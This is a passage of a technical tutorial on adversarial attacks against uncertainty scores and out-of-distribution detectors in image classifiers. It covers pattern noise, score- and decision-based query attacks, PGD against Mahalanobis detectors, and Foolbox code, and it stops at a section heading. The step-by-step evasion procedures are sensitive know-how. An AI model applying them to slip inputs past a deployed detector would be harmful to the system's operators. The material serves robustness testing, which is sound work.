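With noise at σ = 0.5, PriorNet classified every CIFAR-10 and SVHN image as in-distribution, while PostNet classified every image as OOD. The same noise thus acts as an overconfidence attack on PriorNet and an underconfidence attack on PostNet. On DDNet the effect changed direction between σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, so a test at a single noise level could mislead. PriorNet's score separated the two datasets poorly even without noise, so its failure is partly due to the original threshold. Differential entropy also does not distinguish changes in aleatoric uncertainty from changes in epistemic uncertainty.

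The noise in this test was large. Over 3,072 values, σ = 0.1 gives a length of about 5.5, whereas a gradient attack of length 0.5 pushed all four models below chance. By contrast, Barker and colleagues report that all the existing methods they compared struggled with salt-and-pepper noise even at low ε.

### Noise as a test of natural degradation

Engineers also add noise to images to imitate a poor camera, bad weather or a faulty transmission. The test applies each kind of corruption once per image and averages the results. The images still have a correct class, so the main concern is whether confidence falls along with accuracy. If it does, the classifier is right to reject more of the worst images.

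Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large test of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applying 16 types of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every method's accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption increased. Deep ensembles of ten networks had the best accuracy, and under strong corruption they also had the best calibration. Ensembles of five networks kept most of this advantage.

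Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, did well on clean images and mild corruption but poorly on strong corruption. It divides all the logits by one constant fitted to clean validation data. The constant stays the same when the images deteriorate, so it cannot correct for the loss of accuracy. On a dataset of advertising clicks, where the corruption replaced some input features at random, temperature scaling gave worse predicted probabilities than no calibration.

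The ranking of methods on MNIST did not hold on the other datasets. Variational inference was the most robust method on rotated and shifted digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. Averaging several predictions does not always help. *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts* (2024) reports that Monte Carlo dropout gave even less uncertain predictions than a plain network on corrupted medical scans. Both studies measured confidence or total entropy, so they do not show how much of the change was aleatoric or epistemic.

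Deep ensembles did best in this benchmark, yet they were the least robust models when Ledda and colleagues attacked the uncertainty score with gradients.

An attacker can also repeat a random attack and keep the best result. If each draw of noise has a 1% chance of getting an input accepted, at least one of 100 independent draws will succeed 63% of the time. In practice, though, almost every draw fails for some inputs. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 with noise that raised or lowered every colour value by 16 of its 255 levels. The error rate was 22.3% on clean images and about 27% with a single draw. With 10,000 draws per image, at least one caused an error on 46.8% of the images.

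### Perlin and Gabor patterns

Co and colleagues then replaced the random noise with patterns from computer graphics, under the same limit of 16 levels per value. Perlin noise, which film-makers use to create natural-looking textures, starts with random slopes at the points of a grid and interpolates smoothly between them. Co and colleagues added finer copies of the pattern to get a sum S and then computed sin(2πφS), which turns the smooth texture into bands. A higher φ makes the bands thinner. Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch over the image. The brightness of the patch at position (x, y) from its centre is

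g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)]

Here σ controls the size of the patch, λ the width of the stripes and ω their direction. Each type of noise has only four adjustable parameters.

With Inception v3, a single Perlin pattern added unchanged to every image typically caused errors on 57.7% of images, and the best pattern caused errors on 73.2%. For Gabor noise, the figures were 49.1% and 61.8%. The next table gives the percentage of images on which at least one attempt caused an error, with 10,000 attempts for random noise and 1,000 for each type of pattern. All the rates include images that the network misclassifies even without added noise.

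| Network | Clean | Random | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4 | 57.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| Inception v3 | 22.3 | 46.8 | 89.2 | 93.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1 | 38.7 | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20.1 | 37.5 | 72.7 | 79.4 |

Patterns work better because of how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of a patch of pixels. Suppose a filter covers 7×7 pixels in three colours, giving it 147 weights, all of magnitude a. Random changes of ±ε to the pixels largely cancel and typically alter the filter's output by εa√147, or about 12εa. If the signs of the changes match those of the weights, the output changes by 147εa, about 12 times as much. A repeating pattern can do this at many positions at once. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because networks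 trained on photographs tend to learn similar first-layer filters, many of which resemble Gabor patches. Co and colleagues suggest this explanation, and the patterns did transfer well, with one Perlin pattern giving error rates from 45.9% to 86.7% across the five networks they tested.

Adversarial training on gradient attacks helped only a little, as the last row of the table shows. A tester should therefore run pattern attacks even on a model that resists gradient attacks.

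Co and colleagues measured errors in the predicted class and did not test uncertainty scores, but they print the probabilities for one example, a photograph of a tabby cat. The attack changed the network's prediction from "tabby", with a confidence of 0.706, to "shower curtain", with a confidence of 0.236, and raised the entropy from about 0.9 to more than 2. Many acceptance thresholds would reject the attacked image. One image cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to treat a 90% error rate as a 90% rate of accepted errors. To get more errors accepted, the attacker would have to choose a pattern that produces low uncertainty as well as a wrong class.

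### Contrast and blending attacks

Contrast and blending attacks mix the original image x with another image c:

x′ = (1 − t)x + tc

Blending an input x with an image c gives (1 − t)x + tc, where t runs from 0 to 1. If c is plain grey, increasing t lowers the contrast. If c is random noise, this is a blended noise attack. As t increases, a linear score changes linearly from its value at x to its value at c. The change to the input has length t‖x − c‖₂, which is 1.4 for a black-and-white digit that loses 10% of its contrast to a mid-grey c.

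At t = 1 the input is the plain grey image c, so a single query with c measures the model's uncertainty at full contrast reduction. If the model accepts c, enough contrast reduction will get any input accepted.

An attacker who starts from an OOD image can also blend it with an ordinary image that the system accepts. Some blend weight t is certain to work, because t = 1 gives the accepted image. It is harder to find an accepted input that still looks like the original, so the attacker searches for one by querying the system.

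### Searching with reported scores

Score-based attacks use the numbers that a system returns with its answer. The simplest method is random search, which includes Square Attack. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes the basic rule for a misclassification attack: try a random change and keep it if the score of the correct class falls. To attack the uncertainty score U, the attacker changes only the comparison:

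1. Query the system for U(x).
2. Make a random change within the perturbation budget and query again.
3. Keep the change if U has fallen. For an underconfidence attack, keep it if U has risen.
4. Repeat until the system accepts the input, or refuses it in an underconfidence attack, or until the queries run out.

U can be any number the system reports, such as entropy, mutual information or total evidence with the sign reversed. An attacker who also wants the input misclassified can keep only the changes that produce a wrong class.

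The other main method estimates the gradient from differences between scores. Changing one input value at a time takes d + 1 queries per gradient, or 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image. It is cheaper to test m random directions u_i:

ĝ = (1/m) Σ_i [(U(x + μu_i) − U(x))/μ] u_i

where μ is a small step size. When m is much smaller than d, a step along this estimate is about √(m/d) times as effective as one along the true gradient. This is the √(d/m) factor from the work of Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard. On CIFAR-10, 48 directions give an eighth of the true gradient's effect for 49 queries, and 192 directions give a quarter. Even the first of these estimates is about seven times as effective as a random direction.

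Monte Carlo dropout makes both methods harder because the same input gets a different score on each query. If μ is small, this variation can hide the effect of changing the input. Random search may also keep an input whose score was low by luck, so a tester should score the final input again with new forward passes.

Co and colleagues compared how many queries different attacks needed to make Inception v3 misclassify an image. The bandit attack estimates gradients. The best Perlin attack uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next set of parameters using a statistical model fitted to the results so far. The average query counts include only successful attacks.

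| Attack | Query limit | Average queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Perlin, random parameters | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Bandit | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Bandit | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandit | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

The Perlin attack is fast because it searches four parameters instead of 268,203 colour values. It gained little from a higher query limit, since for some images no Perlin pattern works. The bandit attack can make any change within the perturbation budget, and with 10,000 queries it did better.

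Obadinma and colleagues used Square Attack to change classifiers' confidence and counted the queries it needed. On CIFAR-100, 100 iterations were enough to make the networks badly miscalibrated. Across datasets, lowering a confidence near 90% by 10 points took fewer queries than raising it. On German traffic signs, lowering it took an average of 12 queries for the ResNet and raising it took 99, while the vision transformer's averages were 31 and 235. On Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects, the averages were 39 and 226 for the ResNet and 265 and 701 for the vision transformer. Larger networks generally required somewhat more queries.

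These tests used softmax confidence, so they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. But neither can exceed total entropy, which is below 0.05 at a confidence of 0.996 with 100 classes. An underconfidence attack that ends in a tie between two classes raises total entropy to at least 0.69, but the increase could be in either type of uncertainty.

### Searching with decisions alone

Decision-based attacks need only the system's final answer. For an attack on an uncertainty threshold, the relevant answer is whether the system accepts the input. Boundary Attack starts from an image that already gets the desired answer. It proposes random changes that bring this image closer to the original and keeps those that preserve the answer. It needs many queries, partly because rejected changes provide little information.

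Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected changes as well. Their attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, but it would work in the same way with acceptance as its goal:

1. Start from an image that the system accepts.
2. Blend it with the original and use binary search to find the point where the answer changes. Ten queries locate this point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images.
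3. Make B small random changes δu_b around that point x_t, and record φ = 1 if the system accepts the result and φ = −1 if it refuses.
4. Compute (1/B) Σ_b φ(x_t + δu_b)u_b, which points roughly towards lower uncertainty.
5. Take a step in that direction, then return to step 2 with the new image.

The attacker must make the random changes at the threshold, where about half of them are accepted. Further away, every answer would be the same and the sum would contain no information about direction. If the score is smooth, the estimate's expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks. With Monte Carlo dropout, answers near the threshold vary between identical queries, so the attacker may have to repeat each query.

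According to *Back in Black* (2021), the usual way to find a starting image is to add random noise to the original until the predicted class changes. This may fail against a system that rejects noisy images, but the attacker can start from an ordinary in-distribution (ID) image instead. To make the system accept an ID input and misclassify it, the attacker sets φ = 1 only when both happen.

On MNIST, HopSkipJump did better than Boundary Attack with the same number of queries. Natural photographs take more queries to attack, and Co and colleagues say several other black-box attacks need tens to hundreds of thousands per image. Chen and colleagues note that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes, although a service could detect and block a long series of nearly identical images.

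### What a published uncertainty score gives away

Suppose a system refuses images with an uncertainty above 0.30, and a small change to an OOD image lowers its uncertainty from 0.80 to 0.79. A score-based attacker, who sees the uncertainty, knows that the change helped. A decision-based attacker, who sees only whether the image is accepted, gets a refusal both times and must instead start with an image that the system already accepts and search near the threshold. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) treats score-based attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones and harder to defend against.

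That paper, *Random Logit Scaling* and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) all propose defences against score-based attacks on the predicted class. In *Dashed Line Defense*, for example, an attack succeeds if another class overtakes the correct one before the queries run out. A defence that passes such a test could still leave the uncertainty score vulnerable to the same kind of search, so testers should repeat it with U as the objective.

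Hiding the uncertainty score does not help much if the system still publishes its class probabilities, because anyone can compute confidence and total entropy from them. An attacker cannot compute mutual information or total evidence from the average probabilities alone, but can still lower mutual information indirectly by making the average prediction more confident. Rounding the score to one decimal place would hide a change from 0.80 to 0.79, but the attacker could take larger trial steps. If the system hides all its scores, the attacker can still use its refusals in a decision-based attack, though this takes more queries.

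## Why attacked inputs pass out-of-distribution thresholds

An attacked input passes as in-distribution because the attack moves its uncertainty score to the accepting side of the detector's threshold. If an attack makes a digit classifier accept a photograph of a shoe, the photograph still looks like a shoe to a person.

An image can pass an out-of-distribution threshold even when people can no longer recognise it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed CIFAR-10 images by an L2 norm of up to about 16, roughly the norm of the images themselves, while keeping the network's prediction correct and its confidence near 100%. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the original images but only 8% of the most heavily changed ones, which looked like coloured noise. A softmax-confidence detector whose threshold flagged 5% of clean images flagged none of the changed ones.

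### Features trained to separate classes

Most OOD detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from the logits or features of an already trained classifier. Training adjusts those features to tell the known classes apart. The loss has no term for inputs outside those classes, so whether such an input gets unusual features is partly luck. For example, a classifier of vehicles and animals might learn to recognise trucks by their long straight edges. A bookcase also has such edges, so its features may fall among those of the trucks.

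Even without an attack, a classifier's training affects how well a detector works on it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. The detectors' average AUROC rose with network accuracy until accuracy reached 76.19%, the level of the standard training method, and then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, compress the features and make ID and OOD scores overlap more.

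### Confident predictions far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a well-known theorem about how badly a classifier can behave where it has no data. The theorem applies to networks built from the function max(0, t), known as ReLU. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, where each row of V holds one class's slopes.

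The theorem assumes that no region's V contains two identical rows. Under this assumption, for almost every input x, the network's softmax confidence in some class approaches 1 on the scaled input αx as α grows without limit.

The proof follows the ray of points αx outwards from the origin:

1. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and come back to it. There are finitely many, so beyond some distance the ray stays in a single region.
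2. In that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V.
3. One class has the largest slope v_k·x. Exact ties are possible but have probability zero, which is why the theorem covers "almost every" input.
4. The lead of that class over every other class grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

For example, if there are ten classes, the constants a_k are equal, and the leading logit gains 0.5 on each of the others per unit of α, the confidence is 15% at α = 1, 94% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 20. Dividing all the logits by a constant temperature above 1 raises the α needed to reach a given confidence, but the confidence still approaches 100%. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks with the usual pooling layers. The condition on V is very weak, and Hein and colleagues thought a normally trained network was very unlikely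 to violate it.

The theorem concerns softmax confidence and does not carry over directly to total evidence, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, whereas evidence depends on their values. If every logit has a negative slope along a ray, an evidential model that computes evidence as exp(z_k) produces less evidence further out, even though its softmax confidence would approach 1.

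The theorem also doesn't explain attacks with small perturbations, which Hein and colleagues call a related but different problem. It puts no limit on how large α must be, and pixel values have a maximum, so scaled inputs soon stop being valid images. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, the median factor was 8.1. After they clipped the scaled images to the valid range, 99.9% of them still had a confidence above 95%. But at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the total change to the image is far larger than any usual perturbation budget allows.

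### How a small change can multiply the evidence

Small perturbations work because the score can change steeply with the input. For example, an evidential classifier with ten classes might compute evidence as e_k = exp(z_k) and accept an input if the total S is at least 60.

1. An OOD input has z = 1.6 for one class and almost no evidence for the others. Since exp(1.6) is about 5, S is about 10 + 5 = 15, and the system refuses the input.
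2. To reach S = 60, the evidence for that class has to rise to 50. Since ln 50 = 3.91, z has to rise by 2.31.
3. Suppose the gradient of z with respect to the input has length 3. A step of L2 length ρ along it raises z by 3ρ, so a step of 0.77 is enough.

The predicted probability of the class rises from 6/15, or 40%, to 51/60, or 85%. If the input is a 28×28 image and the gradient is spread evenly over it, each pixel changes by 0.0275, or about 7 levels on a 0–255 scale. Random noise of the same length typically moves z only 1/√784 = 1/28 as far, about 0.08 in either direction, which leaves the evidence between 4.6 and 5.4.

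The calculation assumes a constant gradient, but the gradient in a real network varies. Barker and colleagues plot a similar case for a single FashionMNIST image and an evidential classifier trained on digits. As the L2 budget of a PGD attack grows, the total evidence rises past the acceptance threshold.

The exponential makes the attack easier in this example, because adding 2.31 to z multiplies the evidence by ten. If the last layer used ReLU, its output would have to rise by 45, which would take a step of length 15 with the same gradient. But a network with a ReLU output probably needs larger gradients to give its training images comparable evidence, so using ReLU is not a defence in itself.

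### Thresholds tuned on ordinary inputs

Operators choose acceptance thresholds using natural images, and an image's validation score doesn't measure how nearby inputs would score. An experiment by Hein and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give all classes equal probability on noise images. With a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the classifier accepted none of the noise images in the test.

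Hein and colleagues then used 200 steps of PGD to raise the classifier's confidence on the noise images, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, or about 77 of 255 levels. The classifier accepted 98.3% of the attacked images at the same kind of threshold, although they still did not resemble anything in CIFAR-10. The budget was large, but the problem had not appeared in the validation result. When they instead trained the classifier on noise images that they had already attacked, it accepted only 0.8%.

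### Attacks that only raise the classifier's confidence

Attacks that target only the classifier can also fool some detectors. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues started from OOD images and used 100 steps of PGD to make CIFAR-10 classifiers predict a randomly chosen class. A confidence-based detector accepts inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence, so an attack that produces a confident prediction does not need a separate objective for the detector.

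The two detectors tested were among the best at the time. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly alters the input before computing the softmax confidence. The other is a classifier whose training penalises confidence on artificial OOD images. Each detector's threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of attacked OOD images that each detector accepted, with L∞ budgets of 8 and 16 levels out of 255.

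| Source of OOD images | ODIN, 8 | Penalised confidence, 8 | ODIN, 16 | Penalised confidence, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 46.4 | 97.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 74.4 | 47.1 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 42.5 | 98.7 | 45.4 |
| MNIST | 72.6 | 4.6 | 99.8 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 20.9 | 4.2 | 21.9 |

Without an attack, ODIN rejected more than 78% of the images from each source. Its good result on Gaussian noise depended on the network, since nearly all the attacked noise images passed with a different architecture.

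Doubling the budget barely helped the attack on the second detector, which makes the detector look resistant, but the attack was missing inputs that the detector would accept. Even with no budget limit, its success rate was far below 100%, although an unlimited attacker could simply replace the picture with an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, which the detector accepts 95% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients were uninformative.

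They also found that adversarial training mainly protects inputs near the training images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an attack with a budget of 8 levels reached its target class for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, but for 54.9% of VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of Gaussian noise images.

Attacks that start from ID images produce similar results against confidence-based detectors. Lorenz and colleagues added attacked images to OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detectors, to create AdvOpenOOD. They attacked only the classifier and measured whether each of 16 post-hoc detectors gave the attacked images higher uncertainty than clean ones. The next table shows the AUROC of five detectors for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. PGD and FGSM had an L∞ budget of 4/255. DeepFool has no fixed budget and stops at the decision boundary.

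| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.1 | 70.5 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7 | 68.4 | 58.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95 | 52.9 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.2 | 73.3 | 65.1 |

The energy score is −ln Σ_k exp(z_k). If we read the softmax network as a Dirichlet model, this equals −ln S, so an attack that raises total evidence also lowers the energy. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far the input's features are from the closest training features, while Mahalanobis distance, explained below, measures how far they are from the centre of the nearest class.

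PGD pushes images far past the decision boundary, where the classifier is more confident than on clean images. As a result, in almost every pair of a clean and an attacked image, softmax confidence and energy rate the attacked one as more in-distribution. PGD also gives the images unusual features, which the two Mahalanobis detectors pick up. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84.5% against PGD. DeepFool makes smaller changes, which this detector identifies no better than chance. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate and found partial success only with the two Mahalanobis methods.

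*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) finds the same contrast across 14 models. Under PGD attacks of 2, 4 and 8/255, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023. A score based on whether the classifier's decision stays the same when the image is slightly altered reached 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73. A score based on how far the features move under the same alterations reached 0.89 to 0.94. The attacks did not take the detectors into account, and the study does not claim robustness against stronger attacks that do.

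### Attacks on the detector's own score

An attacker who knows the detector can run PGD on its score to get out-of-distribution inputs accepted or in-distribution inputs rejected. This is possible with any score that is a differentiable function of the logits or features, including scores that withstand ordinary attacks.

Mahalanobis distance is an example. The detector fits a Gaussian to the features of each training class, with a separate mean μ_k but a shared covariance matrix Σ. For an input with features z, the squared distance to class k is

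MD_k = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

and the smallest of these is the uncertainty score. An attack that lowers it pulls the features towards the nearest class mean. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary. A slight shift in such a direction changes the score a great deal, which makes the detector sensitive to unusual inputs but can also give an attacker a steep slope to follow.

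In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked this score on a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Typical ID images scored about 1,000 and typical OOD images about 2,800. A barely visible change raised an ID crab image's score from 1,000 to 2,800, and another lowered an OOD aeroplane image's score from 2,800 to 600.

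To compare detectors, Fort attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with 30 signed gradient steps on each detector's own score. The AUROCs below are for changes of at most 1/255.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.3 | 27.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0 | 41.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1 | 71.8 |
| CLIP | 94.7 | below 10 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. The CLIP-based detector compares the image's best match among the ID class names with its best match among the OOD class names. Relative Mahalanobis distance takes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. It was the most robust method here, but its advantage was much smaller when the OOD images came from SVHN. There, its AUROC fell from 97.2% to 43.2%, while the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance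 fell from 99.4% to 34.5%.

Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. With relative Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC after the attack was 78.6% for the pair and about 69% for each network alone. The paper lists the pair's drop as 9.05 points, but its figures for before and after the attack, 97.69% and 78.64%, give 19.05. All these results come from a simple attack, and a stronger one could only lower them.

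An attack's success also depends on which version of the image the attacker can change. Fort's network enlarges each CIFAR image from 32×32 to 384×384 pixels before processing it. The figures in the table are for attacks on the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many values. When the attack could change only the original small image, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell only to 93.1%. A tester should therefore attack the image at the stage where a real attacker could alter it.

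Attacking ID and OOD inputs together degrades a detector more than attacking either alone. Suppose ID inputs score 0.2, OOD inputs score 0.8, and an attack can move any score by 0.35. If the attacker changes only the OOD inputs, their scores fall to 0.45, which is still above the ID scores, and the AUROC remains 1. If the attacker changes both, the ID scores rise to 0.55 while the OOD scores fall to 0.45, and the AUROC drops to 0.

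In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) used PGD to attack the detection score by perturbing ID images, OOD images or both. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a perturbation budget of 8/255, almost all the detectors did worse than random guessing, including several designed to resist attacks.

Those developers reported better results because they used weaker tests. Some attacked the classifier instead of the detector, some did not perturb the in-distribution images, and some used budgets as small as 1/255. An attack on the classifier can be a poor test of a detector because it has a different goal. For instance, raising the classification loss of an in-distribution image tends to produce a confident wrong class, which a confidence-based detector accepts, so the test does little to show whether an attacker could make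 the detector reject the image. Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose a detector trained on attacked inputs, as does *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

Borji's 2026 experiments show how much difference a detector-aware attack makes. Mahalanobis distance flagged 100% of the heavily changed images that softmax confidence had missed. Borji then added the distance to the attack's objective, so that the attack minimised

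cross-entropy + λ × Mahalanobis distance

while keeping the change at an L2 length of about 12. With λ between 0.001 and 0.02, detection fell from 100% to zero, and the network still predicted the original class at least 99% of the time. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different data, also flagged none of the images. The attacker therefore needed to know what kind of detector was in use but not its exact parameters.

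One variant fits a separate covariance matrix for each class. With a properly set threshold, its detection rate also fell to zero under an attack that targeted features from two layers. It had seemed to resist at first, but its original threshold was set on the same data used to fit its Gaussians, and with that threshold it wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images.

### Whether attacked inputs lie off the data manifold

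A 32×32 colour image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and most points in that space look like static. Many researchers picture natural images as lying on a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space, but they disagree about whether adversarial examples also lie on it. If attacked images lie off this surface, a detector that measures the density of training data around an input should be able to catch them.

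Malinin and Gales argue that adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They say a small change usually moves an image off the manifold, where the classifier's decision boundaries continue. An image that is far from any boundary along the manifold may therefore be close to one off it. On this view, an adversarial example is a special kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

The strong results of Mahalanobis distance against ordinary PGD support this view. In Borji's tests, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 98% of attacked CIFAR-10 images but only 70% of SVHN images, which are genuinely OOD. The classifiers that Hein and colleagues trained on attacked noise, but never on attacked photographs, also support this view. Their confidence separated attacked images from clean ones better than that of ordinary networks. The AUROC rose from 0.004 to 0.778 on SVHN and from 0.034 to 0.512 on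 CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 result is still no better than chance.

Malinin and Gales also took the difficulty of evading their Prior Networks as evidence for the account, but the networks may have been hard to evade only because the attacks used a poor objective.

However, some evidence suggests that attacked images can remain in-distribution. Malinin and Gales themselves describe attacks that stay on the manifold, where a natural image close to the original falls in a region that the model gets wrong. No detector of unnatural images can catch these. Mahalanobis distance detected DeepFool attacks no better than chance, which suggests that an image can cross the decision boundary without its features becoming unusual. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that attacked CIFAR-10 images often had a higher density score than the originals.

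Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Lorenz and colleagues give an attacked image the same label, in-distribution or out-of-distribution, as its original, because the attack does not change what the image shows. An in-distribution photograph of a dog therefore stays in-distribution after an attack. By this definition, a detector that accepts it is correct, even though the classifier gets the class wrong and the system acts on that mistake.

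Besides leaving the manifold, an attack needs to move the input in a direction in which the score changes steeply. Random noise almost always moves an input off the manifold too, because almost any direction leads off a thin surface, but in the evidence example, noise of the same length as the attack barely changed the score.

Density-based detection depends more on where the density is measured. Practical detectors usually measure it in the network's features, and a network gives many different images nearly the same features. Borji's adapted images were far from any natural image in pixel space, but their features were close to those of ordinary training images. Feature distance was also less reliable on a small vision transformer, where Mahalanobis distance flagged only 43% to 50% of the changed images even before the attack was adapted to evade it. Estimating density from the pixels avoids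 the classifier's features, but Hein and colleagues cite reports that generative models, which learn to produce images like those in the training set, can assign high density to images from outside it.

The dispute matters less for attacks that start from OOD images. Malinin and Gales place CIFAR-100 and LSUN on the same manifold as CIFAR-10, since all three contain natural photographs. A test for unnatural images would not flag CIFAR-100 or LSUN images even before an attack, so the detector has to identify which part of the manifold the training data came from. Fort's attacks defeated detectors at this task with changes of 1/255.

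## Running the attacks in Foolbox

Foolbox is a free Python library containing many of the attacks described so far. Its defaults assume an ordinary classifier that outputs logits, and count an attack as successful when the predicted class is wrong. Using these defaults on an uncertainty-aware classifier can produce plausible results that have little to do with which inputs the system would accept.

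Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge released Foolbox in 2017. The first version worked with several frameworks for building neural networks, but it was slow. Version 3, released in 2020, is a complete rewrite. According to Rauber and colleagues, it runs natively in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX and attacks a whole batch of images at once.

The latest Foolbox release is 3.3.4, which PyUp dates to 4 March 2024. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed 13,827 downloads in a month but no commits in the past year. Foolbox's developers test with PyTorch 1.10.1, though they expect newer versions to work. The package on conda-forge, another source of Python software, was still at 3.3.1 in April 2026.

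The Foolbox version matters when reading older results. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* lists a "serious bug fix" for the salt-and-pepper attack in version 3.3.1. Before version 3.3.3, the AdamPGD attack did not use the Adam optimiser.

### A basic test

The following code runs L∞ PGD on an ordinary PyTorch classifier of MNIST digits.

```python
import torch, foolbox as fb

prep = dict(mean=[0.1307], std=[0.3081], axis=-3)
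fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(model.eval(), bounds=(0, 1),
                         preprocessing=prep)
epsilons = [0.0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3]
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD()
raw, clipped, success = attack(fmodel, images, labels,
                               epsilons=epsilons)
robust_accuracy = 1 - success.float().mean(dim=-1)
```

The wrapper `PyTorchModel` needs the range of valid pixel values (`bounds`) and any normalisation the network expects (`preprocessing`). The attack then works on ordinary pixel values, which the wrapper normalises before each pass. If the tester normalises the images beforehand, ε is in normalised units. With the standard deviation of 0.3081 used here, a change of 0.1 in those units is 0.031 in pixel units. Normalised pixels also run from −0.42 to 2.82, so bounds set for ordinary pixels would be wrong. Since version 3.3.3, Foolbox has checked that inputs lie within the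 bounds.

The attack returns three results, which Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks* describes as the raw output of the attack, the same inputs with the change clipped to each ε, and a table of success flags with one row per ε and one column per image. Testers should use the clipped inputs, because only those are certain to stay within the budget.

By default, Foolbox's L∞ PGD starts from a random point and takes 40 steps of ε/30, so a pixel can move by at most 1.33ε. Moving a pixel from −ε to +ε takes 60 steps. With a uniform random start, a third of the pixels start too far from their target edge to reach it, even if their gradient never changes sign. Setting `steps=100` or more is therefore worthwhile.

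### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

Foolbox has two main families of attack. PGD and FGSM try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within a fixed budget ε, so Foolbox runs them separately for each ε in the list. The salt-and-pepper attack, like Carlini and Wagner's attack and Boundary Attack, looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Foolbox runs it once and compares the size of that change with every ε.

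Suppose the salt-and-pepper attack first causes an error after turning 39 black background pixels white, a change of L2 length 6.2. At any ε above 6.2, Foolbox returns the attacked image as it is. At ε = 2, it shrinks the whole change to length 2, so the white dots become dark grey, with a brightness of 0.32. The result is no longer salt-and-pepper noise, and Foolbox usually marks it as a failure because the predicted class has changed back to the correct one.

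Once a smallest-change attack has succeeded, a larger budget doesn't make it stronger. It stops near the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high, while PGD can use the rest of the budget to reach a confident error. A flat coverage curve for a smallest-change attack may therefore only mean that the attack stopped early.

### Success flags and acceptance

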